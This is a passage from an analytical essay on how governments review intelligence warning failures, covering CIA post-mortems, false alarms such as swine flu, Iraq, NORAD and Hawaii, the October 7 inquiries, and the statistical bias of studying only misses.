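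The division also wrote one paper about a success. Shryock mentions it in a footnote, without identifying the success, and says that no policymaker or senior intelligence official ever asked for another. He saw no reason in principle why a post-mortem programme should deal mainly with failures, but thought that in practice it probably would.

### Surprises that got no full review

Surprise did not always lead to a post-mortem. Shryock names three major developments between 1973 and 1975 that deserved a more careful review than they received: the leftist coup in Portugal in 1974, the rapid collapse of Cambodia and South Vietnam in 1975, and Cuba's intervention in Angola later that year.

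Nobody asked for a review of Portugal at the time because, as Shryock puts it, the agencies' face "was not visibly red". The division wrote a hasty paper on Vietnam before Saigon fell. Officers judging their own work wrote a second paper on Vietnam and one on Angola. These three cases and the five misses in the table make eight surprises, of which five received full post-mortems. Eight cases are too few to calculate a rate from, but they show that the agencies did not investigate every miss.

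The *Mayaguez* case suggests that pressure from outside the agencies helped prompt investigations. The White House wanted to know at once what the agencies had known, and the staff produced a narrative within three days. Colby ordered a fuller post-mortem only in August 1975, three months after the seizure, when a House committee under Otis Pike was investigating the agencies. Shryock says this was partly to show Congress and the White House that the agencies could examine themselves candidly.

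Whatever Colby's motives, the review was useful. The reviewers learned that South Korea had publicly told its ships to avoid the area, and that American analysts had known this from radio broadcasts. They also found that the first urgent message about the seizure had reached Washington at about 5:30 a.m., roughly two and a half hours before the president heard. The division then fixed several faults in the system for urgent messages.

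In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet national product that went to the military, from 6 per cent to between 11 and 13 per cent. The correction was slow and involved no crisis, but it was public and raised serious doubts about the agency's methods, and Shryock thought it might have deserved a post-mortem too.

Reviewers also did not follow up the warnings that the agencies issued deliberately. After the 1973 war, Colby introduced the Alert Memorandum, a short warning paper that analysts could write quickly and deliver straight to senior officials. The agencies had sent out more than twenty by the summer of 1975, when Colby asked the division to survey them. The division concluded that the system was working well because senior officials were receiving and reading the memoranda. Shryock does not say how many of the events that analysts warned about took place.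 The division could have used the same papers to count hits and false alarms, at least for warnings specific enough to check.

The division tried to look beyond crises. In October 1974 its officers began assessing all important finished intelligence every day, regardless of what happened afterwards. According to a summary for November, more than half of 99 current reports were "marginal" or "filler". The division published its findings in a new journal, the *Review of National Intelligence*, and Marchio notes that the June 1975 issue contained an item headed "False Alarms". Most of that issue is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell which alarms the item covered or what the reviewers concluded about them. The journal ended after its third issue, in August 1976.

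Reviewing colleagues was unpopular work. The division's deputy chief wrote that in some quarters its staff were about as welcome as tax collectors. Some critics asked who the anonymous reviewers were, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency objected to their tone.

Congress did more damage to the post-mortem programme than critics inside the agencies did. The agencies gave several post-mortems to the Pike committee under threat of subpoena. Shryock thinks the committee's staff used them to condemn the agencies and showed little interest in what had caused the errors. The committee also fought President Ford for the right to publish secret material from the post-mortem on the 1973 war. Shryock lists other reasons the programme ended, including the departure of its sponsors and a growing belief among intelligence officers that the reviews were self-flagellation, but he thinks it would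 have survived these without the committee.

Marchio reports in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* that officials stopped asking for post-mortems after the leaks of 1975. In a paper of October 1976, the staff asked whether any future reviews should leave out analysts' judgments, which always drew the most criticism, and cover only how well the system had functioned. The staff eventually decided to write post-mortems only when required, which presumably left the choice of cases even more to outside pressure. An earlier attempt to check the accuracy of estimates systematically, through "validity studies", had also lapsed.

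### Four false alarms that governments investigated

Some false alarms have led to long public investigations. In early 1976 a new strain of influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. Health officials feared a pandemic like that of 1918, and President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. More than 40 million Americans received the vaccine before the government suspended the programme in December, after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The pandemic never came. The virus had stopped spreading months before the first injections, so vaccination was not what prevented it.

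Joseph Califano, health secretary in the next administration, asked the political scientist Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg to review the decision. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they concluded that specialists had been too confident in theories built on little evidence, and that officials had decided too much at once. The government could have made the vaccine in the spring and waited for signs of an epidemic before using it. One scientific adviser, Russell Alexander, had raised this possibility, but nobody pressed the experts on what evidence would justify waiting.

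This criticism is partly open to the same objection as the criticism of a miss. Neustadt and Fineberg knew that there had been no pandemic. If there had been one, a government that kept its vaccine in storage for even a few weeks would have looked negligent. The complaint about overconfidence is stronger, because the experts' evidence would have been just as thin if they had been right.

The largest reviews of a false alarm were about Iraq's weapons. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The Senate's intelligence committee, a presidential commission and a British committee under Lord Butler all investigated. The agencies had warned of weapons, not of an attack, so Iraq counts as a false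 alarm only if the "event" is the existence of the weapons. The case is also unusual because an occupying army could search the country. Without the invasion, the mistake might have stayed hidden for decades.

The Iraq reviews also led to different advice than the 1973 review did. After 1973, Colby created a faster way to send warnings. The presidential commission on Iraq recommended groups of analysts who would challenge accepted views. Marchio quotes its requirement that they take contrarian positions, "not just ones that take a harder line".

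In the other two cases, the investigators looked for a faulty procedure or machine. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) showed a massive Soviet missile attack because test data entered the live warning system. In June 1980, a faulty chip worth less than a dollar caused two more false alarms within a few days, and bomber crews started their engines. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported on the incidents to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and congressional auditors examined NORAD's computers.

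On 13 January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and alerted phones across the state that a ballistic missile was on its way. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. State investigators and the Federal Communications Commission soon found that one person could send such an alert without anyone else confirming it, and that the agency had no correction ready.

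In all four cases people acted on the warning, and the action was expensive, dangerous or frightening. Outsiders could see it or soon learned of it from the press. Investigators could also establish fairly easily that the NORAD and Hawaii alarms were false, since no missiles arrived, and could hope to find a specific fault and fix it. The swine flu and Iraq failures had no such simple cause, but they had harmed people. Califano also belonged to a new administration, which had little reason to protect its predecessor.

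These cases are well known largely because someone investigated them, so their common features may be just as common among false alarms that nobody examined. NORAD's less famous alarms offer a partial check. Hart and Goldwater counted roughly 150 in eighteen months that officers had to assess as possible attacks. Only a handful led anyone to raise the readiness of American forces, and those were the ones that attracted attention in Congress. This fits the idea that a visible response matters more than the error itself in prompting an investigation, though the evidence comes from only one warning system.

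### Why most false alarms escape review

Investigators can work back from the date of an attack, but after a false alarm there may be no particular day when the warning clearly failed. The February 1975 estimate was unusual because it warned of an attack "within a few days", so it could soon be checked. If a warning says that war is likely this year, or that the chance of it is 10 per cent, many months without war may not show that it was wrong.

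Attacks also leave victims and bereaved families, who demand to know what went wrong. A false alarm usually harms people who have less reason to complain, such as reservists who lose two weeks' work. As Grabo remarks, "A non-event attracts no attention." Warnings are usually secret, so most of the people harmed never learn that there was one. The officials who issued the warning or acted on it may prefer to forget it.

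A false alarm can also do harm that only a few people can see. Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than it did that October, according to a note in *Analysis, War, and Decision*. When nothing happened in May, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility with his colleagues. He complained that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers, and so could not persuade them in October, when he was right. His loss of credibility may have harmed Israel far more than the May alert itself did, but nobody could have seen that harm in June.

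Reviewers who do examine a false alarm may be unable to tell whether it was a mistake. The historian Avi Shlaim explained why in his study of the 1973 war, *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976). If the enemy cancels an attack because the warning has removed the advantage of surprise, the analysts have succeeded, but their prediction did not come true and their reputation may suffer. A correct warning that looks false because the response to it prevented the event is called a *self-negating warning*.

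In October 1994, for example, Iraq moved elite divisions towards Kuwait, which it had invaded four years earlier. The United States rushed forces to the region, and the Iraqis withdrew. Outsiders could not tell from what they saw whether Saddam Hussein had meant to invade and changed his mind, or had only wanted to pressure the United Nations to lift its sanctions.

Reviewers need evidence from the other side to tell whether a warning was false, the attack was postponed, or precautions prevented it, and that evidence often comes too late. A reviewer in The Hague in February 1940 could not have known that some of that winter's warnings of a German attack had been sound, and would have seen only that the predicted dates had passed without one. The reviewer might also have credited Dutch precautions with preventing an attack that Hitler had put off for his own reasons. Grabo notes that poor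 weather, late supplies or indecision can delay an attack as easily as the victim's response can.

The paradox is a real problem, but it is also a convenient excuse, because an agency can claim that its warning prevented the attack after almost any false alarm. To be believable, the claim should be supported by evidence that the enemy was preparing to attack, knew about the response and then changed its plans. The alarm of February 1975 does not look like a self-negating warning. Shryock mentions no military response that might have deterred anyone, and he says that the alarming memorandum gave a distorted picture of relations between Egypt and the Soviet Union.

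### The inquiries into 7 October 2023

More than three years after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel still has no state commission of inquiry into it, although an intelligence failure that left more than 1,200 people dead should clearly lead to an official inquiry. After the 1973 war, the government appointed a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, within a month of the ceasefire, and the commission issued its first report the following April.

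The army published the main findings of its own investigations in February 2025, and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, followed in March. A panel led by a retired general, Sami Turgeman, later judged some of the army's investigations inadequate. None of these bodies had the authority to examine the whole government.

The dispute is mainly about who would appoint the investigators. The president of the Supreme Court chooses the members of a state commission, which can summon witnesses and make recommendations about named individuals. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who was in office during the attack, opposed judicial control of the inquiry. He repeatedly called for an investigation without setting one up, and wanted the coalition and the opposition to each appoint some of the investigators (Yonatan, 2026, *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7*). In July 2026, his coalition's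 bill for a six-member committee in place of a state commission passed its first reading while the opposition boycotted the debate (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*).

The election of 27 October 2026 gave a parliamentary majority to a bloc led by Gadi Eisenkot, who had promised a state commission. On 25 November the Knesset, Israel's parliament, voted 65 to 50 for a bill to create one, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026). The vote was a preliminary reading, and the bill must pass three more. The commission would have five members and would have to publish an interim report within a year of its establishment being announced. By 4 December, Netanyahu, now caretaker prime minister, was himself offering a state inquiry while Eisenkot tried to form a government, according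 to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot aims to form government next week as Netanyahu offers state inquiry* (2026).

Shryock warned that policymakers who control a post-mortem may use it to blame their own errors on intelligence, and that intelligence officers who review themselves may shift the blame or deny that there was a problem. The Israeli agencies have reviewed themselves, and the politicians have argued over an investigative body that might judge them. A very damaging intelligence failure created strong public demand for an inquiry, but that demand could not bring one about while the government resisted it.

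The delay will probably make the eventual inquiry less reliable. In *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, Helm (2026) reports that critics fear evidence will be lost and testimony confused. They have good reason to worry about testimony, since the CIA's Iran analysts misremembered when they had held their own opinions after only a few months. Conspiracy theories have also spread without an independent account, according to The Jerusalem Post's *As Israel delays a state inquiry into October 7, conspiracy theories fill*.

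The bill would have the commission examine events from August 2014 to January 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset advances bill to establish state commission of inquiry into Oct. 7*. This period includes nine years before the attack, so the commission could examine occasions when similar signs led to nothing. The army and the Shin Bet have said that Hamas members activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards the night before the attack, and that they had done so before without attacking. But the commission's task would be to explain the massacre and the war, so it would have to decide for itself to examine the nights when no attack followed.

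### The correct warning about Ukraine

A correct warning can also escape review, as the American warnings about Russia's invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 largely did. American officials had warned of the invasion for months and published much of their intelligence, partly in the hope of deterring Russia. If President Putin had called off the invasion, many people would have seen the warnings as another false alarm, like the one over Iraq. The Americans could have said that their warnings had deterred him, but they would have had great difficulty proving it.

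The same agencies wrongly expected Russian forces to take Kyiv within days. At a Senate hearing in May 2022, Senator Angus King contrasted this with their error over Afghanistan the year before, when they overestimated how long the government's forces would fight. CNN reported that month that the agencies had begun an internal review of how they judge a foreign army's will to fight. They had correctly warned of the invasion, but the review concerned their mistaken forecast of how the war would go.

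France had doubted the warning. Its head of military intelligence, General Éric Vidaud, left his post within weeks of the invasion, and French press reports linked his departure to the failure to foresee it. Journalists and scholars have since reconstructed the American success from interviews, but neither government seems to have published a formal post-mortem on it, though agencies may have studied it in secret.

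The American warning would be worth reviewing even though it was right. Russia had also massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, then announced that it was withdrawing them. A reviewer could compare the evidence from that spring with the evidence from the following winter to find out what allowed analysts to distinguish a threat from preparations for an invasion. Without that comparison, an agency may credit its success to a method that would also have predicted an invasion in the spring.

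Governments tend to review errors that do visible harm, provided that someone with the power to order a review wants one. Most of these errors are misses, because the harm from an attack is public, whereas a false alarm usually becomes public only if people visibly act on it. Governments have also reviewed false alarms, including those over swine flu, Iraq, NORAD and Hawaii, and they do not investigate every miss, as Portugal and Angola show. The evidence consists of seven post-mortems and a few famous cases, and nobody has counted the false alarms that were never reviewed.

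## What a sample of misses can and cannot teach

Suppose the government in the worked example orders an inquiry into its analysts' 40 misses, the attacks that came when sign X was absent. The investigators read all 40 files and find that 32 contain another sign, Y, such as a hostile speech by the other country's leader. They report that the analysts ignored a signal in four out of five cases, and they recommend that analysts warn whenever X or Y appears.

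Their count is right, but the recommendation is worthless. Leaders who are quarrelling with their neighbours make hostile speeches all the time, and Y appears in 80 per cent of quiet situations as well as 80 per cent of attacks. Y is also just as common when X is absent as when X is present. So 6,272 of the 7,840 correct silences contain Y too, but the investigators never opened those files.

Statisticians measure the value of a sign by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how often it appears before the event divided by how often it appears when no event follows. Multiplying the odds of an attack by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the sign. The ratio for X is 80/20, or 4. For Y it is 80/80, or 1, so seeing Y doesn't change the odds. When X is absent, the odds of attack are 40 to 7,840, or 1 to 196. They are the same when X is absent and Y is present (32 to 6,272).

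| Rule | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | Warnings that come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn on X | 160 | 40 | 1,960 | 7,840 | 7.5% |
| Warn on X or Y | 192 | 8 | 8,232 | 1,568 | 2.3% |
| Warn on X, and at random in 80% of other situations | 192 | 8 | 8,232 | 1,568 | 2.3% |

Adding Y to the rule produces 32 more hits and 6,272 more false alarms. On average, the analysts would do exactly as well if they drew lots to decide when to warn in cases without X. But a later inquiry that again counted only misses would find a drop from 40 to 8 and would probably call the reform a success.

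A useful sign could be just as common in the 40 files. If sign Z were present in 32 of the misses but in only 10 per cent of the correct silences, seeing it would raise the chance of attack from 0.5 per cent to about 4 per cent. A sign present in 32 of the misses and in 95 per cent of the correct silences would slightly lower the chance. The investigators can tell Y from Z by drawing 40 of the correct silences at random. They should find Y in about 32 of them and Z in about four. Medical researchers study rare diseases in much the same way, by comparing patients with a sample of healthy people.

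### Selection on the outcome

The investigators' mistake was selecting on the outcome, which social scientists also call "selecting on the dependent variable". Blankshain and Stigler (2020), in *Applying Method to Madness*, give the example of a study finding that 80 per cent of successful Senate campaigns raised more than a certain sum. Readers cannot conclude from this that money wins elections without knowing how much the losing campaigns raised.

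Blankshain and Stigler also describe a wartime survey of damage to American fighter aircraft. Military researchers wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had the most holes. A statistician realised that the survey left out lost aircraft, and that the survivors were probably undamaged in the areas where a hit was fatal. An inquiry into misses has the opposite sample, as if the researchers had only the wrecks. They could learn a lot about how aircraft crash, but not how many others flew home with the same holes.

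Hindsight bias makes the mistake harder to notice. Fischhoff's readers found a fact more relevant if it fitted the outcome they had been given, and Y fits an attack very well. A reviewer who thinks the chance of attack must have looked like one in ten, when it was one in 197, in effect gives Y a likelihood ratio of about 22. Once Y seems to explain the attack, the reviewer has little reason to look for quiet situations that also contained it.

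Real inquiries usually have one attack to explain instead of 40, which leaves even more room for hindsight bias. Suppose the file on a tense situation covers 30 features, each as common and as uninformative as Y. About 24 will be present in any file, whether or not an attack follows. After an attack, reviewers could assemble a long and accurate list of "ignored signals" from these features alone.

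### When false alarms are worth their cost

The investigators might defend the new rule by arguing that a false alarm does far less harm than a surprise attack. To check this, write C(false alarm) and C(miss) for the losses from the two errors, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. If the probability of attack is *p*, the expected loss from warning is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm), and the expected loss from silence is *p* × C(miss). Analysts should therefore warn when

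*p* > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)].

This is the earlier *q*/*v* rule in different notation. If every alert causes a loss of *q* and a surprise attack causes a loss of *v*, the loss is *q* greater for a false alarm than for a correct silence and *v* − *q* greater for a miss than for a hit, so the formula gives *q*/*v*.

The formula also means that analysts should accept up to C(miss)/C(false alarm) false alarms for each additional hit. Warning on X produces 12.25 false alarms per hit, so it is worthwhile if a miss does more than 12.25 times as much harm as a false alarm. The table shows the total loss from four rules over the 10,000 situations, counting each false alarm as one unit.

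| Rule | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 50 | A miss costs 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never warn | 2,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Warn on X | 2,360 | 3,960 | 11,960 |
| Warn on X or Y | 8,312 | 8,632 | 10,232 |
| Always warn | 9,800 | 9,800 | 9,800 |

If a miss causes a loss of 10 units, the analysts should never warn, because even X does not make an attack likely enough to justify a warning. At 50 units, warning when they see X is clearly best, although it means nearly 2,000 false alarms. At 250 units, they should warn every time, so a large enough loss can justify thousands of false alarms. Y doesn't help at any size of loss, because any loss large enough to justify warning when they see Y also justifies warning when they don't.

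The formula also shows how far an agency can lower an analyst's threshold for warning by punishing only misses. Suppose that a miss harms the country 50 times as much as a false alarm, which makes the right threshold about 2 per cent. An analyst who fears for his career may feel that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. His threshold would then be 0.1 per cent, and he would warn in all 10,000 situations.

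Like the earlier rule, the table leaves out the harm that each false alarm may do to the next warning.

### Research on organisational learning

Attacks are rare, so an agency has few of them to learn from however it chooses its cases. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) reviews two strategies for learning from rare events: experiencing the event more richly, and simulating experience the organisation has not had. War games are simulated experience. A thorough post-mortem is an attempt to experience the event more richly, and it can correct errors of fact. For example, when Shryock's staff studied the seizure of the *Mayaguez*, they timed the first urgent messages by the time stamps on one operations centre's copies. They later discovered, largely by luck, that a weekend power cut had made the stamps wrong by about half an hour.

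Richer experience of each failure would not show whether Y is worth a warning, however. An investigator could spend a year on each of the 40 files and still find Y in 32 of them. Another article, *Experiencing the Improbable*, distinguishes between treating rare events as probabilities calculated from frequencies and treating them as unique events to make sense of. Most post-mortems take the sense-making view, but judging whether Y is worth a warning requires frequencies.

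*Learning from samples of one or fewer*, by March and colleagues, also discusses how organisations balance agreeing on an interpretation with getting it right. "The analysts ignored Y" is an easy interpretation to agree on because anyone can check it in the files. The article does not claim that the methods it describes will lead to valid knowledge or better performance.

Jerker Denrell, who studies organisational behaviour, criticised business advice for what he called the undersampling of failure. In an article for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell tells students that all successful executives brush their teeth, but nobody thinks toothbrushing made them successful. Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted.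 Denrell thought that failing spectacularly would require the same qualities.

Denrell thinks firms with risky strategies tend to do either very well or very badly, while cautious firms stay near the average. Someone who studies only the best performers will therefore find that they took risks, and may recommend risk-taking to everyone. Information about the failures also tends to disappear, because those firms close or change course. People also describe the same behaviour as visionary if it worked and reckless if it didn't, even when they know as much about the failure as about the success.

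Much of this applies to warning, though inquiries mostly study failures and business books study successes. Both lack a comparison group, so features common to the cases they study look like causes. Denrell's point about risk also applies to the dissenters whom inquiries praise, since an analyst who predicts war every month will be right whenever war comes. But the data on quiet situations need not disappear as the data on bankrupt firms do, because agencies often have the files and could open them.

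Denrell also worked with March on a bias that arises from stopping too soon, which they named the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, explains the name with the image of a cat that has jumped on a hot stove and will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one. People who get a bad first result from something tend to avoid it, so if the result was bad luck they never find out. After a good first result they carry on, and if it was good luck, later results correct them. Opinions that are too low therefore last longer than opinions that are too high.

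Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias remains even if people only reduce their exposure instead of ending it. In his example, an option's results vary around a true average of zero, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results average above zero, but only once more if they don't. A first average of +1 shrinks to about +0.17 after the ten extra tries, whereas a first average of −1 shrinks only to about −0.67 after the single extra try. Although all learners average their results correctly, their mean final estimate is −0.14, and 59 per cent of them end with a negative opinion.

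The hot stove effect applies fairly directly to intelligence sources. If an agency drops an informant after one false report, it gets no more reports and can't learn that the informant was usually right. The effect applies less well to a leader who stops heeding warnings, because he will learn of an attack anyway, though too late to prepare. Alerts can also produce the effect. After one surprise, a government may go on alert at every sign of trouble and credit the alert whenever nothing happens, so it never learns which alerts were unnecessary.

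Denrell also proves the reverse. If people look further into whatever starts badly but not whatever starts well, their opinions end up too high on average, because they correct for bad luck but not good luck. Governments that investigate only failures do something similar, because they don't look further into offices that have merely been lucky. The analogy is loose, because a review examines reasoning rather than just adding another random result. But the reputation of Israel's intelligence chief in the summer of 1973 seems to have grown this way.

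### Israel from the May alert to the October war

False alarms can raise the threshold for action even when nobody reviews them, because the people who received the warnings remember what happened. Their experience is a small sample too. If analysts warn only on X, a leader who has received ten warnings has a 46 per cent chance of having seen none come true. If they warn on X or Y, the chance is 79 per cent.

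Such a record is weak evidence that the warnings are worthless, though a leader who sees it may decide that they are. In the worked example, 98 per cent of random warnings would be false alarms, compared with 92.5 per cent of warnings based on X. A single false alarm should therefore raise the odds that the analysts are guessing by only 6 per cent, and ten in a row should not quite double those odds. Correctly predicting no attack is equally weak evidence of skill, since anyone who always predicted no attack would be right 98 per cent of the time.

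Israeli leaders had heard several warnings of war before October 1973. Egypt and Syria had lost territory to Israel in 1967, and Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted the Sinai Peninsula back. On 1 December 1972, Prime Minister Golda Meir called a meeting about accumulating intelligence reports, according to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*. Defence Minister Moshe Dayan thought that Egypt planned to renew the fighting at the beginning of 1973, starting with local shooting along the Suez Canal. He thought Syria would almost certainly join in, but no war broke out at that time.

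That spring, new reports indicated that Egypt would attack in mid-May. *How onetime rising star Eli Zeira's successive miscalculations cost his country* (2025), a newspaper article reposted on QOSHE, gives the usual account. Dayan and the chief of staff, General David Elazar, began preparing the army for war under the code name Blue-White. General Eli Zeira, who had become head of military intelligence the previous October, said the Arabs would not attack because they knew they were not ready. The Egyptian army soon stood down, and insiders praised Zeira as the one general who had stayed calm.

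After that, neither Dayan nor Elazar would readily challenge him. Betts recorded Elazar's complaint that the May alert had left him without the credibility he needed to argue with the intelligence officers. By the arithmetic above, one quiet month should hardly have changed either man's standing.

Zeira also seems to have been right for the wrong reason. In the QOSHE account, Sadat intended to attack in May, but Syria's president, Hafez Assad, asked for a delay of a few months so his forces could absorb new Soviet missiles and tanks. If so, the warning was sound when analysts gave it, and Israel's alert was not why Sadat held off. Israeli reviewers that summer might not have learned of Assad's request, but they could have asked what evidence Zeira had that Egypt's leaders felt unready.

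*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) challenges this story, using minutes of government and general staff meetings. It argues that neither the government nor the generals thought war was imminent that May, and that the army called up reservists for the Independence Day parade in Jerusalem. The real concern was the Libyan and Iraqi aircraft that had reached Egypt in April. Israeli intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not fight until it could strike inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Once the aircraft arrived, Israeli intelligence could no longer rule out war. The government told the army to be ready by the end of the summer.

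In this version, there was hardly a false alarm. The government warned that war might come at the end of the summer, and it came in early October, so the warning was arguably a hit that the army failed to act on. Minutes are better evidence than memoirs of what leaders thought, and the article blames much of the accepted story on flawed memories and self-justification. But by October, officers could still have remembered May as a false alarm and trusted Zeira more because of it. The episode is therefore weaker evidence that false alarms do harm than the usual account suggests, though it does not rule that harm out.

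In late September, Egypt announced a military exercise near the canal for 1 to 7 October. Large convoys arrived there every night. King Hussein of Jordan flew to Israel on 25 September to warn Meir that Egypt and Syria were planning a joint attack. Israel had already received 11 warnings of war from foreign intelligence sources that month.

On 5 October, Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, even though Zeira still rated war extremely unlikely. Whatever credibility Elazar had lost, he was still willing to act against the intelligence estimate. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, an article from the Israeli research institute INSS, concludes that he did far too little, partly because he and Dayan underestimated how hard it would be for the regular army to hold until the reserves arrived. Better intelligence alone would not have corrected that mistake.

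Early the next morning, the foreign intelligence service, Mossad, warned that the attack was coming. Elazar asked Dayan for immediate large-scale mobilisation and a pre-emptive air strike, and Dayan refused both. According to The Jerusalem Post, he was not convinced that the Arabs would attack, because earlier warnings like it had been false alarms. He also thought the world would not tolerate another pre-emptive strike by Israel.

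The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* shows that the two men still disagreed when they met Meir at 8.05 a.m., and that Dayan proposed only a partial call-up. Meir approved a large one but rejected the air strike. Egypt and Syria attacked at about 2 p.m., before most of the reserves could reach the front. Dayan's reasoning that morning is better evidence than the May story for the claim that past false alarms affected a decision. But those alarms delayed Israel by only hours on 6 October, so they cannot explain the whole surprise.

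Earlier false alarms had made American analysts skeptical of new warnings too, but Shryock gives other reasons for their error. They expected a war sooner or later, but reasoned that an attack would be disastrous for the Arabs and that Arab leaders were rational enough to see this and would therefore not attack. The Israelis' calm reassured them further. The error had so many causes that it is impossible to say how much the false alarms contributed.

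On 4 October, two days before the war began, CIA Middle East expert Samuel Hoskinson still doubted that an attack was coming. He believed that Egypt was holding exercises as it had in the previous two years, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*. An interagency watch report that afternoon indicated that war was not expected. The American post-mortem, quoted in Penney's *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, called the analysts' conclusions "quite simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong.

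The conclusions were wrong, but Hoskinson's reason was not foolish. An exercise held in quiet years as well as in the year of an attack is a sign like Y, so analysts should give it little weight. To show that the analysts should have known better, a reviewer would have to find something in the autumn of 1973 that was absent from the earlier exercises. The reviewer would need Egypt's files for 1971 and 1972, as well as the one for 1973, to make that comparison.

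### What misses can teach

A close study of one miss can still show how a failure happened. Blankshain and Stigler describe *process-tracing*, in which researchers follow a single case in detail to see whether a proposed cause operated as it should have. A table of hits and misses would not show that Dayan cited earlier false alarms on the morning of the attack, which someone had to learn by reconstructing the conversation. Blankshain and Stigler add that researchers should not use the same case both to develop a theory and to test it. An inquiry that draws a lesson from an attack therefore needs other cases to test it.

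Misses are also the right cases for testing whether a condition is necessary for an attack. If analysts believe that no attack comes without X, one attack without X proves them wrong, while no number of situations without an attack could do so. In a joint study in July 1973, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency flatly asserted that the Egyptian army could not cross the Suez Canal in force. The army crossed that October, and reviewers needed no comparison group to establish that the study was mistaken.

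The assumption that Egypt would not fight until it could strike inside Israel is a harder case. A miss can refute a belief about a necessary condition only if reviewers first establish that the condition was absent. The 2013 article argues that the aircraft that arrived in April met the condition. If that is right, the war was consistent with the assumption, although most accounts say the war refuted it. Israel's error would have been to forget that the condition no longer offered any protection.

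Even a necessary condition, one present before every attack, may be far too common to serve as a warning. All 200 attacks in the worked example came from countries with armies, but so did the 9,800 situations that did not lead to an attack.

Some faults can be identified without a comparison because they pass Jervis's test, which is that they would still be faults if events had gone the other way. The *Mayaguez* review found that intelligence officers did not know which offices in the State and Defense Departments were responsible for warning American merchant ships of danger. It also led to the discovery that agencies had different rules for sending the most urgent messages. Officials could have found both faults through an ordinary inspection, but they looked only after the ship was seized.

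An inquiry into a miss can provide strong support for connecting two offices that should have been in touch. It provides much weaker support for adding a warning sign or lowering a threshold, because the value of either change depends on how often the same evidence appears when nothing follows.

### Whether warnings increase after an inquiry

If inquiries into misses push analysts to warn more readily, warnings should become more frequent afterwards. That pressure is real. *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*, from the Israel State Archives, reports that one of Meir's ministers was already asking on the night of 7 October 1973, barely a day into the war, why the army had called up the reserves so late. The Agranat commission recommended removing Zeira and other intelligence officers, and Elazar also lost his post. Shlaim observes in *Failures in National Intelligence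 Estimates* that a search for scapegoats often follows such a surprise, and that Egypt's President Nasser dismissed his intelligence chief after the defeat of 1967.

But no published data seem to compare how often an agency warned before and after an inquiry. The closest is Shryock's rough count of the Alert Memoranda, but the agencies introduced these only after the 1973 war, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. Some of the memoranda may also have replaced warnings that analysts would previously have put in an estimate or a daily bulletin.

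Even a clear rise in warnings would be hard to interpret, because the world might have become more dangerous or analysts might have found better evidence. To tell whether analysts had lowered their threshold for warning, researchers would need to know how probable each attack looked when analysts decided whether to warn, including when they decided not to. The false alarm of February 1975 came little more than a year after the post-mortem on the 1973 war and concerned the same countries. One would expect this if analysts had lowered their threshold, but one would also expect it occasionally if they had not.

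## Reviews that count successes and false alarms

The US National Weather Service checks every tornado warning against what happened next, including warnings that nobody had reason to complain about. This gives it a kind of record that intelligence agencies lack for attacks.

### Tornado warnings

Forecasters issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to Graham (2026), the service's director. A warning covers a marked area for a limited time. Staff later use spotters' reports and damage surveys to check whether a tornado occurred there.

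The *probability of detection* is the share of tornadoes that had a warning, or hits divided by hits plus misses. The *false alarm ratio* is the share of all warnings that were false alarms. Both are easy to calculate for the rules in the worked example.

| Rule | Probability of detection | False alarm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Warn on X | 80% | 92.5% |
| Warn on X or Y | 96% | 97.7% |
| Warn on the better sign from the first section | 90% | 84.5% |

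Detection alone would favour the rule that includes Y, the worthless sign, and only the false alarm ratio shows what Y costs.

Neither measure uses the number of times forecasters correctly gave no warning, which nobody can sensibly count. An intelligence agency could likewise calculate both measures from only its warnings and the attacks that occurred, but to test whether a particular sign predicts an attack, it would also need records of situations in which no attack followed.

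To calculate the official detection figure, the service divides each tornado's life into one-minute segments, so a tornado with a warning for half of its segments counts as half detected. The current targets are a detection figure of at least 72 per cent and a false alarm ratio of at most 71 per cent. The service can therefore meet the second target when seven in ten warnings are false alarms. At 71 per cent, about 2,140 of the warnings in 2025 would have been false alarms.

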